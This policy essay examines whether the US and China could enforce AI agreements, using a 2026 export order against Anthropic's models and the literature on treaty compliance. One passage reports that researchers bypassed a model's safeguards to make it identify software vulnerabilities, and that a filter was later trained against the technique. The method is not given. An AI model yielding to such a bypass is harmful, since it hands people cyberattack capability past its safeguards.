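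The order therefore covered a customer in Toronto and a foreign engineer in Anthropic's American offices, but not American citizens or permanent residents. Anthropic still switched both models off for everyone, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Accounts of the episode often blur this difference. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that evening, described an instruction to suspend all access by foreign nationals. Until the department granted a licence, the effect was much the same. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* goes further, stating that the department forced the company to suspend the models. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026)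 more precisely states that the company itself concluded that compliance meant a complete shutdown. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), from the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes, while the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports only that both models were off by midnight.

#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The bureau runs the Commerce Department's export controls. The requirement applies at once, without public rulemaking. The bureau had sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

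Applying the tool to a model that people use over the internet was new. Users send questions to the company's servers and never receive a copy of the model. The bureau had said in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests many legislators thought the bureau lacked it. One of the two legal grounds in the letter concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order applied to foreigners from every country.

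Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the government's legal framework plausible on its face, since export law covers information that people need to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might include instructions for a cyberattack. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the order targeted the models, not particular answers. It also questions whether ordinary access counts as an export because foreign labs can use it for *distillation*, which means copying a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training on the replies. A programmer can, with effort, reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of a program, but the regulations don't treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

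An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Anthropic complied within hours of the order, although it disagreed with the decision and the department may have exceeded its powers. A legally doubtful order backed by criminal penalties can be enough for a government to stop a lab quickly.

#### Why the government acted

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. Anthropic called the finding narrow. It later reported that every other model it tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an actual exploit.

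Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check the result. The government published no technical evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reported. He also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order and said none had to.

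Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests.

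All of this concerned access to finished models. The order would not have stopped Anthropic's American staff from training a larger one, although the ban on foreign employees might have slowed them. A limit like the one in MIRI's draft agreement applies to the training run, which may take place entirely inside the United States and involve no foreigners, so export law is poorly suited to enforcing it. The episode is good evidence that Washington can halt a release overnight, but much weaker evidence that it could enforce a cap on training without a new law.

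### Contracts and voluntary promises in the United States

The government can also put pressure on labs as a customer. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026) dates the label to March, while Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* dates it to February. Rozenshtein called the label legally dubious, and the company was contesting it in court. Unlike an export order, the loss of contracts doesn't oblige a company to stop anything, so the threat works best on firms that need the government's business.

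President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a third route, inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence on a company that had already shown the government its model. Kessler then told Congress that labs which didn't follow the voluntary path knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". After a government request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to approved customers first. It is hard to tell how much of this cooperation is voluntary.

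Anthropic's position after June is similar. It promised the government early access to new models, quick reports of serious misuse, and computing power and staff for joint research. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and that the specific terms remain undisclosed. Four House members, two from each party, had asked Lutnick in a letter who would decide whether to restore access and by what standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

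Such arrangements would be an awkward way to carry out an international agreement domestically. If the United States promised China that its labs would report dangerous incidents, China could read a statute requiring the reports, but not a private understanding between Lutnick and one company. It would also have no assurance that the understanding covered the other labs or would outlast the administration.

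Private bargains also let a regime pursue its own interests. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies, and Secretary Pete Hegseth used the order to celebrate having "kicked" Anthropic out of the Pentagon. The administration may have acted from a sincere security concern rather than spite, but when officials can choose targets by sending letters to individual companies, outsiders can't easily tell a safety measure from a punishment. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said the negotiations aimed to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, which is a much broader test than whether a safeguard works.

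### How orders travel in China

China's rules for AI companies are more detailed than America's, but enforcement is uneven. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Science and Technology do most of the enforcing. They work largely by campaign, enforcing rules strictly when the leadership makes a subject a priority and more loosely in between. A company may therefore pay more attention to the leadership's current priorities than to the text of a rule. An international limit would need steady enforcement for years, including years in which the leadership cared more about growth.

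Orders also pass through provinces and cities. Local leaders win promotion by delivering growth, investment and prestige, and an AI lab or data centre can bring all three. Anhui province has backed iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, and Guizhou has built up cloud computing centres. An official whose career depends on such a project has a reason to delay an inspection or warn the managers that one is coming.

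#### Four doubtful assumptions in *A Narrow Path*

*A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, leaves these incentives out. It would begin with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful systems. It would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems and require a licence for models above a certain size. National regulators would be able to stop training runs, revoke licences and, in extreme cases, dissolve companies.

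One critic *red-teamed* the proposal (searched for ways it could fail) from the perspective of Chinese political economy and found four assumptions that might not hold.

The proposal requires regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". The critic answered that Chinese regulators answer to the Party and to the ministries above them, and cited the failed attempts to regulate the power sector independently in the early 2000s and the case of Ant Group, a financial technology company. In November 2020 the authorities stopped Ant's share offering two days before trading was due to begin. A regulator under that kind of pressure might start by accepting one under-reported training run and end up complicit in a much larger one. But the Ant case also shows that the leadership can stop a powerful company almost overnight when it wants to. Political control of the regulator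 is not unique to China, since a cabinet member signed the order to Anthropic.

A second assumption is that local governments will carry out what the central government decides. The critic expected some of them to shield favoured labs, as they had once shielded polluting factories.

The proposal also relies on companies to police themselves through review boards and compliance staff. The critic argued that such bodies are often weak in China's competitive, low-margin technology industry. Pinduoduo, an online retailer, built apps that exploited flaws in the Android operating system to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps, and its internal oversight did not prevent this. In the critic's scenario, a lab trains several partial models, each below the licensing threshold, partly on grey-market chips. It passes a basic audit and then merges the models into a far more capable system.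 The lab would still break a cap that counted all the computation behind the merged system, but the violation would be harder to detect. A hundred clusters of sixteen H100 chips, each small enough to escape monitoring under MIRI's draft, could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about 18 days if they worked as efficiently as a single large cluster, though the slow connections between them would make it take longer.

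The last assumption is that a government that wants the treaty when it signs will still want it later. China's reliance on foreign chips gives it a reason to comply, and that reason will weaken as its own chips improve. The critic expected this to be the hardest problem for an ambitious treaty and thought it applied to the United States as well.

This was one person's short exercise, and its illustrative cases are not a systematic sample. The critic also warned against concluding that China can't be a reliable partner, since Washington and the American labs may currently be the larger obstacle. The second and third assumptions matter most here because they describe how a promise could fail even if the leadership still wanted to keep it.

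#### Hidden pollution and inspected reactors

The critic's main evidence about local governments is China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017. Officials in Hebei and Shandong provinces under-reported emissions, disabled monitors and delayed enforcement to protect their industries. The critic says this changed only when Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed the local authorities.

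Research on pollution data supports the first half of this story. The economist Michael Greenstone and his colleagues compared cities' reported pollution just before and just after automatic monitoring began. Reported concentrations of coarse particles rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed there. The air had not suddenly become dirtier, so the earlier figures must have been far too low. The finding complicates the second half of the story, because inspectors were not the only remedy. The automatic monitors also improved reporting by sending readings straight to the central government, without going through local officials.

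Beijing could find AI labs easier to control than polluting factories. There were many thousands of those factories, but only a few labs are at the frontier of AI, so the central government could supervise each of them directly. Local obstruction would be a greater danger further down the supply chain, among data centres, cloud companies and chip dealers. But a forbidden training run is harder to spot than smog, which anyone in Hebei could see, because from outside the data centre looks like any other busy one.

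The critic offered civil nuclear power as a counterexample, since China is widely thought to have regulated it well without independent regulators. The National Nuclear Safety Administration and the China Atomic Energy Authority are both within Party-led ministries. The critic argued that technical competence and outside inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency make the system credible, and concluded that negotiators of an AI treaty should ask China for competence and transparency instead of regulatory independence.

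Chinese nuclear regulation is evidence that the state can supervise a dangerous industry when it wants the same thing as the inspectors, but it is a limited parallel for AI. China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, and its safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency is a voluntary offer. China lists the civilian facilities it is willing to open, and the agency chooses among them. An AI agreement on the same terms would let inspectors into the labs that China had least reason to hide. Labs may also have a stronger incentive to cheat. The operator of a nuclear power plant gains little from breaking safety rules and would suffer badly from an accident, while a lab that secretly trained a forbidden model might gain a great deal.

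The critic also suggested using the Party committees inside companies. Research on food safety has associated greater involvement by Party members with more transparent regulation. A committee that cared about AI safety could tell the leadership what a lab's managers would rather keep quiet, though it would report to the Party and not to a treaty partner.

### What gets lost along the way

Suppose that an order to respect a training cap passes through four links: from the leader to a ministry, from the ministry to a local government, from the local government to a lab, and from the lab's managers to its engineers. If each link carries out the order 90 per cent of the time and failures are independent, the engineers comply with probability

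0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

The order fails about a third of the time, even though nobody in the chain is especially unreliable. An agreement also has to hold at every lab it covers, so the last column below gives the chance that five labs all comply, assuming each has its own chain and failures are again independent.

| Reliability of each link | Links | One lab complies | All five labs comply |
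|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 66% | 12% |
| 90% | 3 | 73% | 21% |
| 99% | 4 | 96% | 82% |

In the second row, the ministry deals with the labs directly. That helps, but making each link more reliable helps far more.

Real failures are rarely independent. If the ministry, the local government and the lab all suspect that the leader isn't serious, they will tend to ignore the order together. If each link still has a 90 per cent chance of working, the chance that one lab complies could be anywhere from 60 per cent, if no two failures ever coincide, to 90 per cent, if they all do. The 12 per cent chance that all five labs comply is also too low if they answer to the same ministry, because a failure there would affect every lab at once. A leader who finds out that an order has failed can also repeat it.

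That depends on information coming back from the labs to the government, and the same people control that information. In the American case, the government learned of the flaw in Fable 5 from a report by Amazon's researchers. Paul Triolo told VOA that an incident channel would need domestic reporting rules on both sides, and that each government would probably need technical staff dedicated to the task. Without such staff, a ministry might be unable to judge whether a lab's report was true.

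### The same control can serve a secret violation

A short and reliable chain carries any order, including an order to cheat. The arithmetic even favours the cheat. To keep a cap, a government needs all five labs to obey. To break it, a government needs only one. If it gave the secret order to all five, with the same four links and 90 per cent reliability, the chance that at least one would carry it out is

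1 − (1 − 0.66)^5 ≈ 0.995.

A government that wanted secrecy would more likely ask a single lab, and it would pick one close to it. An order that reached a military lab through two links would succeed 81 per cent of the time.

Whether stronger control over the labs makes an agreement safer therefore depends on what the regime wants. If the agreement forbids systems that might escape human control, rulers have their own reasons to enforce it, and their power over the labs helps everyone. If it restricts surveillance or military AI, a regime may prefer labs that can't refuse its orders. A company with some independence might decline the work or challenge the order in court, which would make it harder for the regime to cheat. But that independence also lets a reckless company resist a government that is trying to keep its word.

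Control also makes a violation harder to excuse, which tends to favour compliance. A government known to command its labs can't easily blame a rogue company or, in Putnam's terms, pass off a voluntary defection as an involuntary one. After June 2026, Washington would find it hard to claim that it had known about a dangerous deployment but had been powerless to stop it, and Beijing would have the same trouble after Ant. Either government could still say that it hadn't known, which might be true if the training run were hidden inside an ordinary data centre.

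## Who inside a country can make its government keep a promise

A government that commands its labs can still decide to cheat, and foreign penalties may hurt the people in power too little to stop them. Pressure from inside the country could make up the difference. Under the rough condition for compliance, a regime that felt a tenth of the foreign penalty expected to gain 10 by cheating and lose 5. If it also saw a 50 per cent chance of losing 10 to a scandal at home, its expected gain would fall to 5, equal to its expected loss from the foreign penalty, and it would just about comply.

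People inside a country can make its government keep a promise only if someone learns of the breach, objects to it and has some way to punish the leader. Voters, ruling elites, legislatures, courts and organised interest groups can all do this, but any of them may prefer that the government cheat.

### Voters and the price of backing down

Most research on audience costs, the penalties a leader faces at home for going back on her word, concerns threats of war. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition, in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. Backing down carries an audience cost that grows as the public confrontation goes on. Because a bluffer would rather avoid this risk, a leader's continued escalation helps the opponent learn whether she is prepared to fight.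 In the model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than autocracies.

The model assumes that audiences punish leaders who back down. The political scientist Michael Tomz tested this in 2007 with survey experiments about imaginary crises. Respondents disapproved more of a leader who made a threat and dropped it than of one who never made it. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in similar experiments that this extra disapproval shrank sharply when the president could cite new information that justified backing down.

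Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for the same effect in real crises since 1945. They rated the clarity of American threats, surveyed crises involving other democracies, and studied several cases closely, including Suez in 1956 and the Iran hostage crisis. They chose cases that the theory should explain easily, and still found hardly any evidence for it. Leaders usually worded their threats vaguely enough to leave a way out. The public cared more about whether a policy was good than whether the leader had been consistent. They found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for not carrying out a threat to use it.

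Defenders of the theory answer that punishment is rare because leaders who fear it avoid making empty threats. Snyder and Borghard accept that this makes the effect harder to observe, but point out that leaders do sometimes drop a threat, and researchers can see what happens to them afterwards. The experiments are also weak evidence about real politics, because they draw respondents' attention to a broken promise that voters following the news might hardly notice.

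### Elites and crowds in autocracies

Weeks (2008) argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that an autocrat can face audience costs even without elections, provided that powerful people at home are able and willing to act together against him, they think worse of him for backing down, and foreigners can see that he is vulnerable.

Senior officials may all want the leader gone but find it hard to act together, and an official who acts alone risks prison. If the leader controls the secret police, officials can't safely find out who agrees with them. If he also controls appointments, they may lose their own jobs when he falls. Nikita Khrushchev did not fully control either. His colleagues secured the KGB's cooperation before removing him as Soviet leader in 1964, and nearly all the top officials kept their posts.

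Weeks tested the argument on military disputes between 1946 and 1999. If foreign governments believe a country's threats, they should be less likely to respond with military action of their own. After adjusting for differences such as geography and military power, Weeks estimated how often the target would do so:

| Country making the threat | Chance of a military response |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy | about 27% |
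| Single-party regime | about 27% |
| Military regime | about 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime, in which power belongs to one leader | 48% |

By this measure, a politburo can be as effective an audience as an electorate, but the data have problems. Snyder and Borghard cite a review by Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser showing that, in several such datasets, a large share of the disputes involved no relevant threat. Downes and Sechser later built their own dataset of military threats and found no relationship between regime type and whether a threat succeeded. A 2017 recoding of the disputes data found no differences between regimes in how often targets responded, which casts doubt on the high figure for personalist regimes as well.

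Weeks's reasoning about elites is still useful for judging China, even if the percentages are unreliable. China has a single ruling party, but Xi Jinping has ended the limit on presidential terms and removed many senior officers. The more he controls security and appointments, the less his colleagues can do if he breaks an agreement. Outsiders can't be sure how much power those colleagues still have.

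Crowds can also put pressure on an autocrat. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argued that nationalist protests are risky for the Chinese government because they are hard to suppress and might turn against it. Allowing them therefore shows foreigners that a concession would be dangerous at home. The government allowed large protests in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but held protesters back in 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter. Weiss found that these choices affected what American officials believed about China's resolve. According to ChinaFile's summary of Weiss's later book, *Powerful Patriots*, suppressing a protest can send the opposite message, because it shows that the government will accept political damage at home for the sake of cooperation.

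These crowds punish weakness towards foreigners, so they would be more likely to protest against American inspectors in a Chinese data centre than against a secret training run. The government also has some influence over what they think. *Authoritarian audiences, rhetoric, and propaganda in international crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments in China. According to a summary by PoliSciData, respondents disapproved when their government threatened force and then did nothing, but approval rose when propaganda presented restraint now as a step towards success later. Beijing could probably use similar arguments to defend an AI limit or to justify abandoning one.

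### Whether a promise works like a threat

None of this research directly shows that leaders face consequences for breaking treaties. Weeks left the credibility of treaty promises to later research, and Snyder and Borghard studied only threats, noting that the theory generally treats threats and promises differently.

When a leader drops a threat, the public finds out within days and the leader looks weak. Fear of that shame is supposed to make threats credible. But a leader who secretly exceeds a limit on training may not be found out for years, and if the news does come out, many citizens may see a government that refused to let a rival get ahead. The shame of backing down could then work against an agreement.

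Treaties do have two advantages over threats. They can be much more precise, which removes the loopholes that Snyder and Borghard found in most threats, and they last long enough for opponents of a breach to organise. In a survey experiment on trade agreements published in 2014, the political scientist Stephen Chaudoin found that learning a policy would break an agreement mattered mainly to Americans who had no firm view on trade, and affected people who already wanted or opposed the policy much less.

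A leader who breaks an AI agreement will probably face pressure mostly from people who wanted the limit anyway, and partly from people with no strong opinion about AI. Having been promised the limit makes its supporters a little angrier and gives them a standard to cite. This fits what Snyder and Borghard found about crises.

### Legislatures and courts

In May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal, under which Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. International inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Obama had made the deal in 2015 as a political commitment and never asked the Senate to approve it as a treaty, so Trump needed nobody's permission to leave. Trump had also campaigned against the deal, and his supporters would have seen staying in as a broken promise.

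Requiring Senate approval would have made the deal harder to conclude, but might not have made it harder to leave. President George W. Bush used the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's exit clause to withdraw in 2002 without a vote in Congress. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether he had the power to do so. Approval by two-thirds of the Senate is evidence that a promise has support in both parties, but it does not guarantee that a later president will keep it.

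A legislature can do more by writing the promise into domestic law. In the United States, many treaties have no force in court until Congress does this. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the cases of Mexican prisoners who had been denied help from their consulates. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that the ruling did not bind Texas without an act of Congress. Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín, that summer, and the United States was in breach of its international obligation.

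Judges can force a government to act when the law gives them grounds to do so. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 per cent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020, in a case that an environmental group had brought under a human-rights treaty. An American statute that capped training runs and let citizens or rival companies sue could give judges similar grounds. The president could withdraw from the agreement, but the cap would remain law until Congress repealed it. Secret military projects would probably escape such lawsuits, because outsiders wouldn't know about them and the government could refuse to release the evidence.

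China's legislature formally ratifies important treaties, but both it and the courts work under the Communist Party's leadership. Chinese law could help Party leaders impose a cap on a disobedient lab, but it could not help a lab or a citizen make those leaders keep to the cap.

### Organised groups that gain or lose

Agreements create winners and losers at home, and the winners have a reason to enforce them. In *Why Comply?*, Dai (2005) models a government's decision to comply as depending on how many votes the competing groups can deliver and how much they know about what the government is doing. Even a large group has little influence if it can't tell whether the government is cheating.

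Suppose that breaking a cap on AI training would win a government 1 per cent of the vote, through donations and jobs from the AI industry, but would lose it 4 per cent, among voters who want the cap, if they found out. If the chance of discovery is 20 per cent, the expected loss is 0.8 per cent, which is less than the gain, so the government does better by cheating. It does better by complying if the chance is 30 per cent, because the expected loss rises to 1.2 per cent. An independent body that published the size of each large training run could raise the chance of discovery enough to make complying the better choice, even if voters' opinions stayed the same.

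Democracy doesn't guarantee that the people who want a government to comply will win. In *The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance* (Dai, 2006), the effect of democratic institutions depends on which groups gain from compliance and how much political influence they have. In a working paper discussed on the political science blog Duck of Minerva (2013), Chaudoin made the related point that an international institution may mobilise people who want the government to comply, but people who stand to lose will mobilise too.

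Voting rules affect how likely a democratic government is to keep an international promise. Rickard (2010), in *Democratic differences*, found that governments that depended on winning individual districts were more likely to break world trade rules against narrowly targeted subsidies. A subsidy to one factory town can win a seat, and a data centre could appeal to a member of Congress for the same reason.

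The losers from an AI limit would be few, rich and well informed. Labs and chipmakers would know how much a cap cost them. The public's main benefit would be avoiding an accident, so citizens couldn't point to anything the agreement had done for them. Unions that want to slow job losses and insurers that might have to pay for accidents are better placed to organise than the general public. The labs may also be divided, because a lab that already obeys the cap has a commercial reason to report a rival that doesn't. It would also understand the technical evidence better than most voters.

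In China, independent unions and campaign groups can't push the government to keep its promises. The organised interests with access to the leadership are mostly ministries, provinces and large companies. A regulator whose budget and status depended on the agreement might defend it within the government, and so might a company that needed the foreign chips China received for complying.

### Whether democracies keep their agreements better

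Brett Ashley Leeds argued in 1999 that democratic leaders can make more credible commitments because breaking a promise does them more political damage at home, though the same pressure makes it harder for them to adapt to changing circumstances. Military alliances offer a test of this argument, since a war shows whether an ally does what it promised.

Early research suggested that countries' allies joined them in war only about 25 per cent of the time. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) questioned that figure because many treaties apply only in particular circumstances. A country that has promised help against one enemy doesn't break its promise by staying out of a war with another. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, took the treaties' terms into account and found that states fulfilled their commitments about 75 per cent of the time. Violations were more common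 among non-democracies and major powers, and after a state's power or political system had changed. China is both a non-democracy and a major power, and the United States is a major power.

Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*. They tested whether allies actually intervened in wars and found that democracies were less reliable. They suggested that this is because elections regularly bring in governments that don't share their predecessors' aims, and because organised interests can dominate a decision that most voters don't follow closely. The Iran deal fits the argument about elections well, although one case can't settle which effect is usually stronger.

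Gibler and Nieman's *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously* found no difference between democracies and other regimes once it also modelled how states develop. The evidence therefore doesn't justify assuming that the United States would keep an AI agreement more reliably than China, though the two would probably break it in different ways. An American breach might well be public, with a newly elected president announcing that the agreement was a bad deal. A Chinese breach might be quieter, because the same leaders would still be in power and would have reason to keep up the appearance of compliance.

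### Agreements that states already meant to keep

High compliance can also be misleading. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states mostly keep their agreements because the agreements require little beyond what the states would have done anyway. According to Duck of Minerva, states are unlikely to join institutions that require things they don't intend to do, so some scholars think the institutions merely screen out the states least likely to comply.

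A hypothetical ban on letting AI order a nuclear strike has 90 signatories, 88 of which never intended to let AI do so. Compliance is 98 per cent if the other two cheat and 100 per cent if they comply. The ban changes two governments' behaviour in the second case and none in the first. The compliance rate is therefore barely different for a useless agreement and for one that changed the behaviour of every government it could have affected.

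States can also avoid breaches by promising less. *Careful Commitments*, a study of alliances between 1815 and 2003, found that democracies were more likely to promise each other only to consult in a crisis. Democratic allies that keep their promises may do so more because the terms were drafted cautiously than because voters enforce them.

Downs and his colleagues concluded that agreements that demand a large change in behaviour need stronger enforcement. A cap that stopped the leading American and Chinese labs from training their next models would demand such a change. We can infer little about whether governments would keep that promise from evidence that they usually keep easier ones.

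Signing can still have some effect. A government that joins with no plans to break a rule may be tempted later, and by then the agreement may have created officials, laws and supporters that make a breach harder.

### China's treaty record

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, a former National Security Council official, calls China's record of keeping arms-control commitments "poor" and thinks it would probably not abide by a limit on AI. He recommends tighter export controls to increase American leverage. He gives no examples of commitments China has broken, but he does offer reasons for its reluctance to make them. He says prominent strategists in the Chinese military see arms control as a contest in which the great powers try to keep their lead, and partly blame the Soviet Union's decline on its concessions.

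Some well-known cases support him. In the early 1990s China promised to follow international guidelines on missile exports, and the United States then imposed sanctions over transfers of missile technology to Pakistan. China also rejected a 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea, although the tribunal was set up under a convention China had ratified. In 2021 Britain declared that China was in continuing breach of the 1984 treaty on Hong Kong's autonomy. The Hong Kong case is the most relevant to domestic enforcement, because the people who benefited from the treaty had protested in enormous numbers in 2019. Beijing responded with a security law under which the authorities imprisoned many of their leaders.

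China's record on arms treaties suggests the opposite. China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and it accepts international inspections under the latter. It announced a halt to nuclear testing in July 1996 and signed the test-ban treaty that September, though neither China nor the United States has ratified it. The State Department said in 2020 that activity at China's test site raised concerns about very small explosions, but this did not prove a breach.

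The closest parallel to a presidential understanding on AI is probably the promise Xi and Obama made in September 2015 not to steal trade secrets by hacking. The security company FireEye reported the following year that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but the decline began in 2014, before the promise. In 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. If the promise had any effect, it faded within about three years, as relations between the two governments worsened.

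China's record of keeping its commitments is mixed, as is America's. China's reliability seems to have depended on its interests, and to have had little to do with Chinese character or a general disregard for law. It has mostly kept commitments that required little of it or that it had already decided to accept, and has been less reliable where its leaders thought territory, political control or technological progress were at stake. An AI limit would affect at least two of those three interests.

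### Promises that nobody at home can invoke

People inside a country need to know the terms of an agreement to make their government keep it. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI has no published text, so a senator who suspected a breach could quote only the two different summaries that Treasury Secretary Bessent gave on television. A Chinese officer who quoted those summaries could not be confident that his own government accepted them.

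A secret understanding is even harder to enforce from inside a country, although governments sometimes keep one. In 1962 President Kennedy privately assured the Soviet Union that American missiles would leave Turkey, and they were gone by the following spring. American voters couldn't have held him to this promise, because they didn't know about it. Kennedy had his own reasons to comply, since the missiles were obsolete and Moscow could have embarrassed him by revealing the bargain. Secrecy can therefore help a leader make a concession that the public would oppose, but it is much less suitable when the public wants a limit that the leader would rather escape.

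Publishing an agreement does expose it to pressure from people who dislike restraint. When French forces challenged Britain's position on the Nile at Fashoda in 1898, the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, was inclined to be flexible. According to Snyder and Borghard, an angry public and hard-liners in his cabinet pushed him to stand firm. An American president might face similar pressure if reports suggested that China was cheating on a training cap, even if the reports were wrong. Since most Americans want both slower AI development and a lead over China, the same voters could demand that the president keep the limit one year and abandon it the next.

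Regular evidence that the other side is complying would make that demand less likely. A published numerical limit, backed by a domestic law, would also give supporters of the agreement something definite to defend. An engineer who knows that the cap is 10^24 FLOP can recognise a run of twice that size as a violation without having to interpret what two presidents meant. Her knowledge will reach a court, a newspaper or a foreign inspector only if she can report it without losing her job or her freedom.

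## Agreements that leave the population out

Nothing the United States and China have agreed to on AI would protect an engineer who reported her own government's violation. Neither government had much reason to ask for such protection, since it would benefit her rather than them. An agreement can therefore restrain how a regime treats a rival while doing nothing for the regime's own people, who may live under the agreement for decades, even after the regime has lost power.

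### Why other states seldom punish harm to a regime's own citizens

States enforce many agreements through *reciprocity*, in which a state harmed by a breach responds in kind or withholds something the violator values. If China secretly exceeded a cap on AI training, the United States could abandon its own cap, and that prospect would give China a reason to comply.

Reciprocity works poorly for a promise not to identify protesters with AI, because a breach harms only the violator's own citizens. If China broke such a promise, the United States could answer in kind only by identifying American protesters, which would not trouble Beijing. Sanctions would also do Americans more harm than good. If a secret training run would do the United States 20 units of harm, a penalty that halves that harm is worth imposing even if it does 5 units of harm to the United States itself. A penalty for surveilling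 Chinese protesters would also do 5 units of harm to the United States, but would prevent none there. The chance of punishment in the rough condition for compliance therefore falls close to zero, even if everyone knows about the breach.

Treaty law reflects the problem. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state suspend a treaty after another party's serious breach, except for provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties. A government may not mistreat prisoners even if its enemy does. The exception is humane, but it means a state can't deter breaches of these provisions by threatening to suspend them in return.

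Other states may at least complain. In 2012 the International Court of Justice allowed Belgium to pursue Senegal for failing to prosecute Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad accused of torture, without requiring Belgium to show any special injury. Governments seldom use such rights. Article 21 of the United Nations Convention against Torture, which is optional, lets states bring complaints against each other, but none did in the convention's first thirty years.

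Governments sometimes act on behalf of people in other countries, as many did against apartheid in South Africa, usually after years of pressure from their own voters. A regime deciding whether to spy on its critics can't rule out a foreign response, but it has much less to fear than one deciding whether to deceive a rival army.

### What human-rights treaties have changed

Human-rights treaties are the best available test of promises that mainly protect a government's own citizens. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) examined 166 countries' records on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in parliament over nearly forty years. For torture, she and her researchers read the US State Department's annual reports for 1985 to 1998 and rated each country from 1 (little or none) to 5 (widespread).

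| Agreement | Average torture rating of countries that had joined | Average of countries that had not |
|---|---|---|
| UN Convention against Torture | 2.70 | 2.76 |
| Article 21 of that convention | 2.06 | 2.85 |
| European torture convention | 1.86 | 1.67 |
| American torture convention | 3.26 | 2.96 |
| African Charter on Human Rights | 2.99 | 2.65 |

Countries that had joined the UN convention tortured almost as much as those that had not, and members of each of the three regional agreements had worse records than eligible countries that had not joined. The large gap is for Article 21, which exposes a government to complaints. Governments with bad records were much less likely to accept it.

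These averages can't show what a treaty does, since the same conditions may lead a country both to ratify and to behave well. Hathaway therefore predicted each country's rating from its wealth, wars, population, level of democracy and previous year's record, and checked whether ratifiers did better or worse than predicted. She found no treaty whose ratification was reliably associated with better practice. Ratifiers of the Convention against Torture had worse ratings than predicted, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once she allowed for lasting differences between countries. This suggests that the result reflects which countries ratify at least as much as what ratification does to them. Full democracies that ratified did better than predicted on genocide, civil liberties and women's representation, but not on torture.

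Her explanation is that a treaty lets a government express a position as well as accept a duty. If other states reward the government for that position and nobody checks its conduct, ratification can reduce the pressure to reform. She also cautions that worse governments may simply be more likely to ratify, and that outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

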